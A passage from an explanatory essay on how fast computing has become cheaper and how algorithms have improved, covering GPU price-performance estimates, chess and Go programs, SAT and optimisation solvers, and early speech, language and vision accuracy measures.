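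The doubling time depended on which GPUs Epoch counted. It was 2.95 years for the best-value GPU in each month and 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used, though the difference between those 26 and the full set could have been due to chance. Epoch suspected that the 26 improved faster partly because laboratories spent more to get top GPUs, and recommended 2.5 years as the best general figure.

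Coyle and Hampton, two economists at Cambridge, asked whether slower progress in computing could explain the fall in productivity growth since the mid-2000s. They concluded that it could not, because the decline in the cost of computation had slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier". Their price data do not support the claim that there was no earlier slowdown. Averaged over four SPEC benchmarks, the cost of CPU computation fell tenfold every 5 years from 2000 to 2005 and every 11 years from 2005 to 2015. The amount of work a CPU could do on many tasks at once, unadjusted for price, did keep growing at its earlier pace until about 2015.

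After 2015 the average for CPUs improved so slowly that a tenfold gain would take 71 years. Much of this slowdown comes from one of the four benchmarks, on which cost rose. Coyle and Hampton suggested that demand for computers with good floating-point performance, along with pandemic shortages, might have pushed prices up. On the two benchmarks that measure throughput, the rates after 2015 imply tenfold gains in about 20 and 24 years.

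Coyle and Hampton also analysed Epoch's GPU data, allowing the slope to change in 2015. The time for a tenfold gain rose from 7 years before 2015 to 12 years after. Epoch's single line through the whole period averages over this change. To combine GPUs with CPUs, Coyle and Hampton had to guess how much of the world's computing each one did. Assuming GPUs did 1 percent in 2006, the combined cost after 2015 fell tenfold every 54 years if their share grew by 10 percent a year, and every 12 years if it grew by 30 percent.

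The newest estimate uses actual sales instead. Epoch AI divided the total performance of 24 types of AI chip sold each quarter between 2023 and 2025 by the total amount buyers spent on them. It found that performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, or doubled every 1.7 years. The 90 percent confidence interval for annual growth is 36 to 66 percent. Epoch AI (2026) lists this as its current figure.

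Three years is a short time for such an estimate, and the growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The prices are also not quite comparable, because Epoch used Nvidia's selling prices, which include a large profit margin, but used what Google and Amazon paid to have their own chips made.

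### Which differences are real

Some of the disagreement comes from units. Nordhaus gave growth rates in natural logarithms and Coyle and Hampton in base-10 logarithms, but both wrote them as percentages, so comparing the figures directly makes growth seem to have collapsed. Nordhaus's "60.8 percent" for the years after 1995 means that computing per dollar grew 84 percent a year, and Coyle and Hampton's "19.5 percent" for 2000 to 2005 means 57 percent a year.

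Much of the gap between AI Impacts and Epoch's 2022 study comes from the choice of products. AI Impacts looked for the cheapest computation available, and Epoch's closest equivalent is its series of the best GPU in each month. Computing per dollar in that series rose tenfold every 9.8 years. The confidence interval of 8.5 to 11.7 years overlaps with AI Impacts' range of 10 to 16, so the two groups' results were closer than their headline figures suggest.

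Whether either rate counts as a slowdown depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. Using the same list of prices for both measures, Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 analysis found that MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years. Epoch's figure of 8.2 years for GPUs is close to their FLOPS figure, so it shows almost no slowdown from the FLOPS trend over the whole computer age, but a large one from the rate of the 1990s.

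The slowdown in CPUs is harder to dismiss, because Coyle and Hampton used the same family of benchmarks throughout and linked successive versions through machines tested on both. Growth fell after 2005 on all four benchmarks, though on one the fall was small enough to be due to chance. The slowdown began around the time clock speeds stopped rising. Coyle and Hampton's finding for GPUs after 2015 also rests on a single method, but prices varied so much between products that the time for a tenfold gain could be anywhere from 9 to 20 years.

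The switch from CPUs to GPUs may explain what puzzled Grace. If the cheapest computation moved to a different type of chip, prices would drop below the old trend at the switch even if each type was improving slowly. Wikipedia's list of the cheapest hardware of any kind, which moves to GPUs in its later years, shows computing per dollar rising tenfold every three years from 1997 to 2015. The list is a poor source, because AI Impacts could not substantiate its last entry, which was more than ten times cheaper than anything else AI Impacts found. Even without that factor of ten, the list shows a tenfold rise about every four years.

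So the price of the cheapest computation may have kept falling at its old rate for some years after progress in CPUs slowed. That helps only programs that can use GPUs, and the gain from switching comes once. AI did switch, so the relevant growth rate for AI became that of computing per dollar on GPUs and other AI chips.

### A thousandfold gain

Suppose a forecaster in 2015 believed computing had to become a thousand times cheaper before some kind of AI would be affordable. If prices fell at a constant percentage rate, the wait would be three times as long as for a tenfold drop in price.

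| Source of the rate | Tenfold gain takes | Thousandfold gain takes |
|---|---|---|
| Older trend, from about 1990 | 4 years | 12 years |
| Cheapest GPUs, 2011–2017 | 10–16 years | 30–48 years |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 8.2 years | 24.5 years |
| Best GPU each month, 2006–2021 | 9.8 years | 29 years |
| GPUs after 2015 | 12 years | 37 years |
| AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 5.8 years | 17 years |

At the old rate, the forecaster's date is 2027. At Epoch's rate for all GPUs it is 2039, and at AI Impacts' range of rates it falls between 2045 and 2063. The forecaster can therefore be right about how much computation the AI needs and still be wrong about the date by decades.

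One comparison by Epoch gives a rough idea of which rate has been most accurate so far. Nvidia's P100 chip came out in 2016 and its GB300 in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it is about 37 times more cost-effective. Over those nine years, cost-effectiveness would have risen by a factor of about 180 at the old trend, about 13 at Epoch's 2022 rate, and between 4 and 8 at the rates in AI Impacts' range.

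By this comparison, computing for AI improved much more slowly than it had in the 1990s, but much faster than AI Impacts' figures implied. However, the comparison covers only two chips, and its measure differs from the older ones. Epoch multiplied operations per second by the length of the numbers, so two 8-bit operations count the same as one 16-bit operation. AI chips also have special circuits that multiply grids of numbers much faster than the chips do general arithmetic. It makes sense to count that speed for neural networks, but other programs may benefit little from it.

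### Tuomi, Kurzweil and the meaning of "exponential"

An earlier dispute about these trends was partly about terminology. In 2002 and 2003 the researcher Ilkka Tuomi criticised the claim that computing had followed exponential trends. Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers he had used: one at MIT in 1967 that ran at 0.25 MIPS and cost several million dollars, and one he had bought recently that ran at 1,000 MIPS and cost $2,000. He wrote that if Tuomi was right, these machines "never really existed", and accused him of trying to prove that progress was "flat (i.e., linear)".

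Tuomi had not said that progress was linear, and his view did not imply that the two computers were imaginary. Muehlhauser and Rieber, who recount the exchange, thought that the two men were using "exponential" differently. Tuomi used it in the strict sense of growth with a constant doubling time, while Kurzweil used it very loosely.

Kurzweil's example shows how much the two meanings differ. If "several million" means four million, his second computer gave about eight million times as much computing per dollar as the first. That growth is enormous, but two data points can't show whether the doubling time was constant or varied as much as it does in Nordhaus's table, where it ranges from 0.9 to 3.2 years.

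Forecasters need Tuomi's stricter meaning because, to get a date from a trend, they have to assume how the growth rate will behave. The simplest assumption is that it stays the same. A forecaster who knows only that computing improves very quickly by everyday standards cannot tell whether a thousandfold gain will take 12 years or 48.

### The argument for faster-than-exponential growth

Kurzweil thought computing had been growing faster than exponentially, and some people still defend that view. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from his chart of price-performance since 1900 and adds a 2023 graphics card, AMD's RX 7600. The card did about 21 trillion operations a second for $270, and the author says it falls close to Kurzweil's curve.

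The argument is that each computing technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, until another replaces it. A study of GPUs alone will therefore miss the jump to the next technology, so the author trusted the longer record. A curve fitted to that record implied a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023 and shorter doubling times after that. On that curve, computing would be roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with about ten times cheaper on an ordinary exponential.

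Commenters on the post raised several problems. The author had fitted the curve to Kurzweil's by eye. One commenter could not see how it led to a thousandfold gain in seven years. Doubling every 0.93 years for seven years gives a factor of only about 185, so the doubling time would have to fall further, and quickly, to reach a thousand. The author had read the thousandfold figure off the chart, and offered a hundredfold gain as a minimum.

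A former chip designer argued that the recent data showed a slowdown. In Wikipedia's list, successive hundredfold gains after 1997 took six, nine and eleven years. Another commenter brought up physical limits: transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

The author answered that prices can fall without any improvement in the chips, for instance if manufacturers accept lower profits or become more efficient. Nvidia's margins leave room for lower profits. The chip designer found much less room in the accounts of AMD, which made the card on the author's chart. AMD earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue in 2023.

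The long record gives the argument less support than it seems to. Nordhaus's growth rates after 1945 fall for forty years, jump, and then fall a little. Much of the apparent acceleration since 1900 comes from the difference between slow growth before 1944 and faster growth since. The point about replacement is stronger, because the move to GPUs made computation cheaper than progress in CPUs alone would have done. Specialised AI chips could do the same. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, though the way Epoch priced Google's chips overstates their advantage.

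In Epoch's series, the performance that an average dollar of sales bought rose about 2.5 times between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, while the predicted doubling every 0.93 years would have raised it nearly eight times. This is an early and imperfect test, because the post was about the cheapest hardware and most of the money went to Nvidia's high-margin chips. Growth since mid-2024 has been close to the predicted rate, though a new generation of chips arrived in that period. Performance per dollar would now have to double about every six months for the average dollar to buy a thousand times as much by 2030.

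## Faster algorithms for chess, Go, optimisation and other exact problems

A better algorithm makes a result cheaper, just as a better chip does. Grace reported in 2013 that, across the areas she studied, gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the estimate "with low confidence". At Epoch's 2022 rate, chips alone would take 24.5 years to make a computation a thousand times cheaper. That would fall to about 12 years if algorithms improved as fast as chips, and to about 16 if they added half as many doublings a year.

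Five of her six areas are games or well-defined calculations. The sixth, machine learning, covers speech, language and vision, where researchers mostly measure accuracy instead of speed.

### Subtracting the hardware

In some areas somebody had already run old and new programs on the same computer, and Grace could read the software's contribution directly. Elsewhere she took the total progress and subtracted an estimate of what hardware had contributed:

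software progress ≈ total progress − hardware progress × the value of each unit of hardware progress

For chess, software's yearly contribution is the total rating points gained minus the points gained from faster hardware, which is the number of times computer speed doubled that year multiplied by the points each doubling is worth. When progress is measured in speed-ups, the subtraction uses logarithms, because speed-ups multiply. If a program runs 1,000 times faster and the computer is 100 times faster, hardware supplied two of the three factors of ten and software supplied one.

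Whether progress in chess looks exponential or linear depends on the measure. Each time a program's speed doubles, it examines twice as many positions, but its rating rises by a roughly fixed number of points. Grace therefore warned against reading much into claims that progress in some field is speeding up or slowing down.

### Chess

The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades to 2013. A program 50 points ahead of another would score 57 percent against it on average. With a lead of ten years' gains, it would score 95 percent.

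To find out how much of this came from hardware, Grace needed to know how much a faster computer raises a chess program's rating. A chess program looks ahead through a branching tree of moves and replies, and David Levy and Monroe Newborn estimated that it must run six times as fast to look one level deeper. In the 1970s Ken Thompson had copies of his program BELLE play each other at different depths. Each extra level added about 200 points at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Together these figures imply that doubling the speed raises a program's rating by up to 77 points.

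A more recent estimate comes from the Swedish rating list, whose organisers replaced their test computers in 2008. The new ones had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores, and 64-bit software instead of 32-bit. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace estimated from other tests that doubling the number of cores adds 30 to 60 points and that switching to 64-bit software adds about 30. Together, the extra cores and the 64-bit software would account for 90 to 150 points, which leaves at most 30 of the observed 120 for the doubling in processor speed. The usual guess on chess forums was that doubling the speed adds 60.

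These estimates imply very different contributions from hardware. Before 2004, single processors were getting more than 50 percent faster each year, or about 0.6 doublings. At 77 points per doubling, hardware would explain about 45 of the 50 points gained each year, and at 30 points per doubling it would explain about 18. Grace concluded that hardware accounts for about half of the progress, which is within this range, but she called the estimates very noisy.

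The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) give better evidence that software mattered, because they rate programs on equivalent hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, was rated 2,892, and the later Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102. Grace gives the difference as 204 points, but the ratings she quotes differ by 210. By 2013 Komodo, the top program using the same number of processors, was 256 points above Rybka 1.1, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone.

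The average is misleading, because nearly all of the gain came in a single jump late in 2008, when Deep Rybka 3 appeared. CCRL and another list, CEGT, both show the jump with unchanged hardware. The jump on the Swedish list was bigger, because Deep Rybka 3 and new computers were introduced there at the same time. The difference was roughly the 120 points that the new computers had added to the average program. Someone who had only the Swedish list could easily have credited the whole jump to hardware.

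Grace saw little progress after that jump. Some of the later rating changes didn't reflect changes in playing strength. All of CEGT's top programs lost around 200 points at the start of 2012, presumably because the organisers had changed their method. The author of Houdini, then the top-rated program, said that he owed a great deal to open-source chess programs, so Grace also looked for a burst of progress from them in the ratings, but she couldn't find one.

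A 2013 MIRI essay gives a higher figure for progress in chess software. IBM's Deep Blue played at Kasparov's level in 1997 with about 1.5 trillion instructions per second, and Deep Junior did so in 2003 with 0.015 trillion. That is a hundredfold reduction in computation in six years, or a doubling of efficiency every 0.9 years. At 30 to 60 rating points per doubling, software alone would have added 33 to 66 points a year, which leaves little or no improvement to attribute to hardware. But the comparison involves only two programs, and "Kasparov's level" is a loose standard. If one program was 100 points stronger than the other, the true reduction could differ from the quoted figure by a factor of three to ten.

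### Go

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and one amateur rank is worth about one stone. Grace found that programs had improved by about a stone a year for three decades.

The early record of computer Go is uneven. Until 2000, the winner of the Ing Cup, a tournament for Go programs, could play strong young human players for prizes that grew as its head start shrank. The smallest head start with which a program won dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but didn't change in three other years. Later ratings from KGS, an online Go server, are more reliable. A version of the program Zen gained nearly one rank a year there from 2009.

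In tests of three programs, doubling the computation added about 100 Elo points in the middle of the range, giving a program roughly a 65 percent chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power. The gain shrank as the programs got stronger. Grace concluded that hardware could again account for about half of the progress. Her evidence was weaker than for chess, because programs on KGS could run on any hardware, and their owners tended to use better machines for more important competitions.

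Her data end in 2013. That March, the program Crazy Stone beat a veteran professional, Yoshio Ishida, with a head start of four stones. If programs had improved by one stone a year, they would have caught up with him in about 2017 and with the world's best players later. Instead, AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 with no head start. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

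A forecaster who had extended the trend would have been late by a year or two, or perhaps several, depending on how much stronger Lee was than Ishida. The trend was more misleading about how progress happens. Grace had described algorithmic improvement as mostly incremental, but AlphaGo gained several stones at once by using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. Her method would also have trouble attributing the gain, because it counts the computer that a program uses during a game, and AlphaGo relied on a great deal of computation for training beforehand.

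### Boolean satisfiability

A solver for Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, must either find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula or prove that none exist.

Grace used the SAT competitions of 2007, 2009 and 2011, which ran on nearly the same hardware. For each repeated problem, she divided the fastest time in the later contest by the fastest time two years earlier. She averaged these ratios, so a one-second problem counted as much as a one-hour problem. The organisers generated new random problems each year, so for those she compared the 25th and 75th percentiles of the best times. The table gives the annual reduction in solving time.

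| Type of problem | 2007–2009 | 2009–2011 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial and handcrafted | 13% | 36% | 19% |
| Random, 25th percentile | 6% | 31% | 12% |
| Random, 75th percentile | 23% | 45% | 29% |

In her summary she gives a lower range, 5 to 15 percent a year, and doesn't explain the difference, which affects the comparison with hardware. A 19 percent cut in time makes a solver 24 percent faster, almost the same as the 23 percent annual improvement in single processors after 2004. At 5 to 15 percent, solvers would have improved only a quarter to two thirds as fast as the processors.

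The averages also combine very different cases. After two years, some problems took almost as long to solve as before, while others took a tiny fraction of the time. The gains were largest on hard problems. Solving got 24 percent faster each year for problems that had first taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9 percent for those that had taken less than a second.

Estimates of progress in SAT solving can depend heavily on how the problems are selected. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected old solving times for problems he chose to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. The competitions, where nobody could choose problems with hindsight, showed gains of tens of percent a year. Even Marques-Silva's lists include a problem, c6288, that no solver finished within the time limit between 1994 and 2008.

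In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) separated the effects of hardware and software by experiment. They got a 1999 computer working again, ran solvers from 2016–2019 on it, and ran solvers from 1996–2003 on a 2019 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver of each generation solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
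|---|---|---|
| Best old solver | 73 | 93 |
| Best new solver | 106 | 195 |

New software on the old computer beat old software on the new computer, 106 to 93, so Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites the test as evidence that algorithms were "just as impactful" as hardware.

The other two results complicate this conclusion. The new computer let the old solvers solve 20 more problems and the new solvers 89 more. Of the total gain of 122 problems, 20 came from new hardware alone, 33 came from new software alone, and the remaining 69 required both. Subtracting hardware's share therefore gives no single right answer here, because that share depends on which software is running.

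The number of problems solved does not directly measure speed. The test problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, and developers have often tuned their solvers on this set, which may have favoured the newer ones. Fichte and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not hold for other problems or solvers.

### Factoring and physics

The record for factoring a large number into primes rose steadily from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or 5.5 digits a year. Part of this rise came from using more computing. Contestants could take as much time as they liked, and the processor time used to set a record has grown by a factor of about ten thousand since 1990. Grace couldn't tell how much of the rise was due to better algorithms.

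Her evidence on physics simulation comes mainly from a 2004 report that argued for more large-scale simulation. One of its charts shows software and hardware contributing about equally to faster simulations of magnetic fusion. The report also says that between 1970 and 1995, computers became a thousand times faster, while better algorithms sped up simulations of model spin systems, a standard subject in materials physics, by a further factor of ten million. Given the report's purpose, these are probably favourable examples.

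### Grötschel's production plan

The most quoted example of algorithmic progress comes from linear programming. A linear program is a problem of finding the best plan that satisfies a list of constraints, for example how much of each product a factory should make with limited labour and materials. If some quantities have to be whole numbers, such as the number of warehouses to open, the problem becomes a mixed integer program, which is usually much harder to solve.

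Martin Grötschel reported that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988, with the computers and algorithms of the time. In 2003 it took about a minute. There are about 43 million minutes in 82 years, so the model had become 43 million times faster to solve. He divided the gain like this:

43,000,000 = 1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms)

Over 15 years, the 43,000-fold speedup from algorithms averages 43,000^(1/15) ≈ 2.04 times a year, and the 1,000-fold speedup from processors averages 1.58 times a year. Algorithms therefore doubled the speed about every year, while processors took about a year and a half to do so. The 82-year figure must be an estimate, since nobody can have timed a calculation that long.

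In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology used this example to argue that in many areas algorithms had contributed far more than processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, object that linear solvers are only one case and may not be typical. Grace had already written that the example was very likely chosen to show a large speed-up. She thought the whole field of mixed integer programming had a similar problem, since its fast progress was the reason people had drawn attention to it.

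The blog post *big problems with big iron* (2011) notes that most of the thousandfold gain in processor speed came from higher clock rates, which almost stopped rising the year after the example ends. Robert Bixby, who developed and sold solvers for both kinds of problem, reports in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012) that between 1988 and 2004, algorithms made linear programming 3,300 times faster and computers made it another 1,600 times faster. The standard algorithms then also stalled, with essentially no improvements from 2004 to 2012.

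Extrapolation would also have failed twenty years earlier. In the mid-1980s, after nearly 40 years of work on the main method, specialists thought it had little room left to improve, but the 3,300-fold gain came after that.

### Did mixed integer programming double every year?

Grace's figure of a doubling each year for mixed integer programming comes from Bixby's tests of CPLEX, a commercial solver. He ran twelve versions, released between 1991 and 2007, on nearly 1,900 real-world problems, using identical computers. For each pair of consecutive versions, he calculated the average speed-up on the problems that at least one of the two could solve within 30,000 seconds. Multiplying the eleven speed-ups gave a factor of more than 29,000, or a doubling every 1.1 years.

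*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions directly and found only a 68-fold average speed-up. That is a doubling every 2.6 years, for the same product and period as Bixby's 29,000-fold estimate. The time limit explains much of the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the limit, so most of its recorded times are far too short. Bixby's chain of comparisons reduces this bias by measuring each step on problems that had become solvable. But it multiplies gains from different sets of problems, so the 29,000-fold figure need not hold for any particular set.

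*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) also raises the question of Bixby's motive. He designed the benchmark and did the analysis while he was chief executive of Gurobi, which sells a rival solver, so he had a reason to show large gains.

The biggest improvement in his record came in 1998 with version 6.5 of CPLEX, which was more than ten times as fast as the previous version because its developers had implemented some thirty years of published theory. Annual figures for algorithmic progress can therefore reflect when a company adopts ideas, which may be long after someone discovers them.

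The gains continued after 2007. Bixby reported that Gurobi's solver got 16 times faster between 2009 and 2012, and *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, independent of hardware.

In a broader study, Koch and colleagues compared the fastest of several commercial solvers from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020 on each problem. They also ran unchanged old code on old and new computers to measure the contribution of hardware alone.

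| Source of the gain, about 2001–2020 | Speed-up | Doubling took |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 times | 4.6 years |
| Linear programming algorithms | 9 times | 6.3 years |
| Mixed integer programming algorithms | 50 times | 3.5 years |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms gained 73 percent as much as hardware in linear programming and 131 percent as much in mixed integer programming. Grace's ratio of 50 to 100 percent was therefore fairly accurate, although the estimate of a doubling every year was not. Algorithms and hardware both improved much more slowly than in Grötschel's example.

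The factor of 50 is an average over problems that both generations could solve, so it leaves out some of the largest gains. None of the old solvers could solve 149 of the problems in one standard test set, even with 24 hours for each problem, and the new solvers finished many of them quickly. Koch and colleagues describe a common pattern in which better algorithms first make a problem solvable, then algorithms and hardware both make it faster to solve, and once it is easy, further gains come mostly from hardware. A huge linear program published in 2008 shows why this progress is hard to quantify. No solver could solve it that year, in 2009 one took 139 days, and about a decade later it took 16.5 hours. Koch and colleagues call the progress in the first year "infinite", and the later progress was a factor of 200.

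Other biases inflate the measured speed-ups. Developers had tuned the newer solvers on the standard test problems, and people tend to add a problem to a collection because it is hard for existing solvers, which leaves more room for improvement. Researchers can also get almost any speed-up they like by excluding more of the easy problems or allowing more time for the hard ones.

Progress has continued. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold. It also notes that linear programming solvers now make increasingly effective use of GPUs, which none of the leading solvers did in 2020.

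### A survey of textbook algorithms

To avoid choosing problems by how fast they had improved, Sherry and Thompson went through 57 textbooks from 11 areas of computer science and listed every problem that the textbooks treated as important and that had an exact solution. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different ways to solve the same problem. They then searched more than 1,100 papers for improvements.

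They measured how the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, n, in the worst case. One example is finding the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest total. The first method, from 1977, needs about n³ steps. Others soon cut this to n² and then to n log n, and a method from 1982 needs only n. For a list of a million numbers, the last is a trillion times faster than the first. The growth rate has not improved since.

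The annual rate of improvement between two algorithms that are t years apart is

(steps in the old algorithm / steps in the new algorithm)^(1/t) − 1

This depends on n, because an algorithm with a lower growth rate gains more on a larger problem.

| Size of problem | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
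| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families barely improved at any of these sizes. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because new algorithms no longer needed an exponential number of steps. The results vary so much that the six areas in Grace's report can't establish a typical rate, especially if, as one reader suspected, they were chosen largely because their data were easiest to find.

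The survey measures something different from her results, so it doesn't directly contradict them. Sherry and Thompson count an improvement as zero if the problem still takes an exponential number of steps afterwards. This applies to the practical gains in SAT solving and mixed integer programming, where solvers got much faster on problems that people actually have but still take an exponential number of steps in the worst case. The survey also excludes approximate methods and gains from using several processors.

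It also describes progress as large, rare steps, whereas Grace found mostly smooth improvement. Both can be right, because a commercial solver combines dozens of techniques and its benchmark averages over many problems, so a sudden gain in one technique or on one problem has little effect on the overall result.

### Why would algorithms improve as fast as hardware?

Hanson saw an early draft of Grace's results and found them odd. A few large companies make computer chips, with enormous budgets and close coordination. Algorithms come mostly from small groups of people who watch and copy each other. Yet the growth rates seemed to be well within a factor of two. In *why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on his blog, he considered four possible explanations:

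- Both are digital technologies, which people can reason about formally, and perhaps all such technologies improve quickly. But many digital technologies don't.
- Both kinds of developer use software in their work, so better software might speed up both. Accounts of the two fields don't give this much weight.
- Better algorithms might be what makes each new generation of chips possible. Hanson had not heard anyone describe chip-making that way.
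- Researchers might always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but lack the computing power to explore them. Faster hardware then lets them find the good ones.

He preferred the last explanation, and later added a variation, which is that some algorithms have a high overhead and are faster only on large problems. Suppose one method takes n² steps and another takes 1,000 × n. The second is faster only when n is more than 1,000, so it is no use to someone whose computer can handle just 500 items. When computers can handle larger problems, people switch to the second method, and this looks like algorithmic progress even though the idea is old.

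The history of optimisation offers some support for this. According to Bixby, the IBM computers introduced around 1970 let people try methods that would have been unworkable on the previous generation. One earlier machine had only tape storage, which forced its mixed integer solver to search in a very inefficient order. The time leap test is also consistent with this, since modern SAT solvers gained far more from a modern computer than old solvers did.

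Hanson also predicted that progress would slow for algorithms that work one step at a time and continue for parallel ones, because single processors had almost stopped getting faster while parallel hardware was still improving. Linear programming partly supports this. The simplex method, which nobody had managed to run well in parallel, improved little after 2004, and a rival method that does run in parallel increasingly beat it on large problems. SAT solving is a counterexample. Grace's competition data measure the total time used by all processors, so running in parallel gives no advantage, yet solvers improved faster from 2009 to 2011 than in the two years before.

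The similarity between the rates of algorithmic and hardware progress may partly reflect which examples were chosen. Hanson's evidence consisted of Grötschel's example, a few similar reports and Grace's draft. Many of the textbook algorithms did not improve, while others improved far faster than any chip, and the median improvement matched hardware progress only for problems with about a trillion items.

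The explanation affects what we should expect after human-level AI, the question that Grace's report was meant to inform. Hanson argued that if hardware limits the search for algorithms, software is less likely to make huge gains by improving itself. The 1998 version of CPLEX is evidence against a strong form of this view. Researchers had modified commercial solvers in 1983 and 1987 and shown that the neglected techniques could solve real problems that had seemed intractable. The computers of the 1980s were already good enough, but users waited more than a decade for a company to put the techniques into its product.

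## Accuracy in speech, language and vision

Machine learning had the least encouraging record of the six areas Grace studied, with "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy" over recent decades. Her report came out in December 2013, 14 months after Geoffrey Hinton and his students had won an image-recognition contest by a large margin. She mentioned their result but had almost no data from after it.

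### How researchers count mistakes

The usual score for transcription is the word error rate. It compares the program's text with a reference transcript written by a person:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the program got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference. In *Babel*, a briefing for the US intelligence research agency IARPA, Harper (2011) gave the example of someone saying "it is hard to recognize speech" and the program writing "it's hard to wreck a nice beach". "It's" counts as a match for "it is". "Wreck" and "beach" are wrong and "a" and "nice" are extra, which makes four errors for six reference words, or 67 percent. A program that adds enough words can score above 100 percent. Every word has equal weight, so leaving the "not" out of an instruction raises the error rate as much as leaving out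 an "um".

Translation is harder to score because a sentence has many good translations. The BLEU score measures how much the program's wording overlaps with translations written by people:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the program's single words that also occur in a reference translation, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four-word sequences. The penalty stops a program from scoring well by writing only the few words most likely to be correct. A score of 1 means the wording is identical to a reference translation, which even an excellent human translator would rarely achieve.

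Researchers use average precision to measure how well a program finds objects in pictures. The program ranks pictures by how confident it is that they contain, say, a dog. For each picture that does contain a dog, the scorer calculates the share of pictures with dogs up to and including that one, then averages those shares. If only the first and third pictures contain dogs, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

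ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and its yearly contest used 1,000 categories. Many photographs contain several things, so the contest let a program name five categories per photograph. An answer counts as correct if the right category is among the five (AI Index, *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, 2019). Top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five categories is right.

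### The record before the ImageNet result

The longest series is for speech. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* began in 2002, but the institute had tested transcription programs since the late 1980s. Its chart of the results, which Harper reproduced, starts with people reading aloud from a limited vocabulary and moves on to news broadcasts and telephone conversations, later in Arabic and Mandarin as well as English. NIST kept adding harder tests, so the chart has no single trend line to extend. It also marks human error as a band from 2 to 4 percent. Harper labelled the space between that band and the results for news and conversation a "performance gap".

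Grace's figures for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure, cover two decades.

| Year | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 60–77% | 23–40% |
| 1992 | 90% | 10% |
| 2005 | 92.0% | 8.0% |
| 2007 | 90.6% | 9.4% |
| 2008 | 93.2% | 6.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first three years. The textbook that supplied the last three figures says they are not directly comparable. It also reports that critics thought researchers might be fitting their programs to a few favourite collections of text.

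For translation, she had data on only one year of change, which is too short a period to reveal a trend. Most of the groups that entered NIST's contests for translating Arabic or Chinese into English in both 2008 and 2009 scored better the second time.

Face recognition improved much faster. NIST set each program to wrongly match only one in a thousand pairs of photographs of different people, and counted how often it failed to match two photographs of the same person. The best programs failed 79 percent of the time in 1993, 54 percent in 1997, 20 percent in 2002 and 1 percent in 2006. The tests used different sets of photographs, so better cameras probably explain part of the gain. Grace thought that effort had also grown, and noted that the US Department of Defense doubled its yearly spending on biometrics between 2007 and 2011. Most of the improvement, however, came before 2007.

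The PASCAL challenges tested whether programs could identify and locate objects in pictures. In some years the organisers ran new programs on old pictures so that results could be compared across years. Progress in locating objects was slow in 2011, and some scores fell.

### The case for diminishing returns

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in May 2012 that the best software for most vision and language tasks tends to level off "considerably below human abilities", after which further gains are very difficult and very slow. He said there were important exceptions.

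In an email that Grace quotes, Davis described how this usually happens. A trivial method gets a fairly high score. For example, a program that assumes a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun is right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. A moderate amount of work brings a clear improvement, and a huge amount of data and tuning brings a bit more. After that, researchers can only keep tuning for smaller and smaller gains. He recalled a candidate for a job in machine translation whose BLEU score was 0.37 when the competition had 0.35. The difference looked small to Davis, but his department's expert told him that two points were really hard to get.

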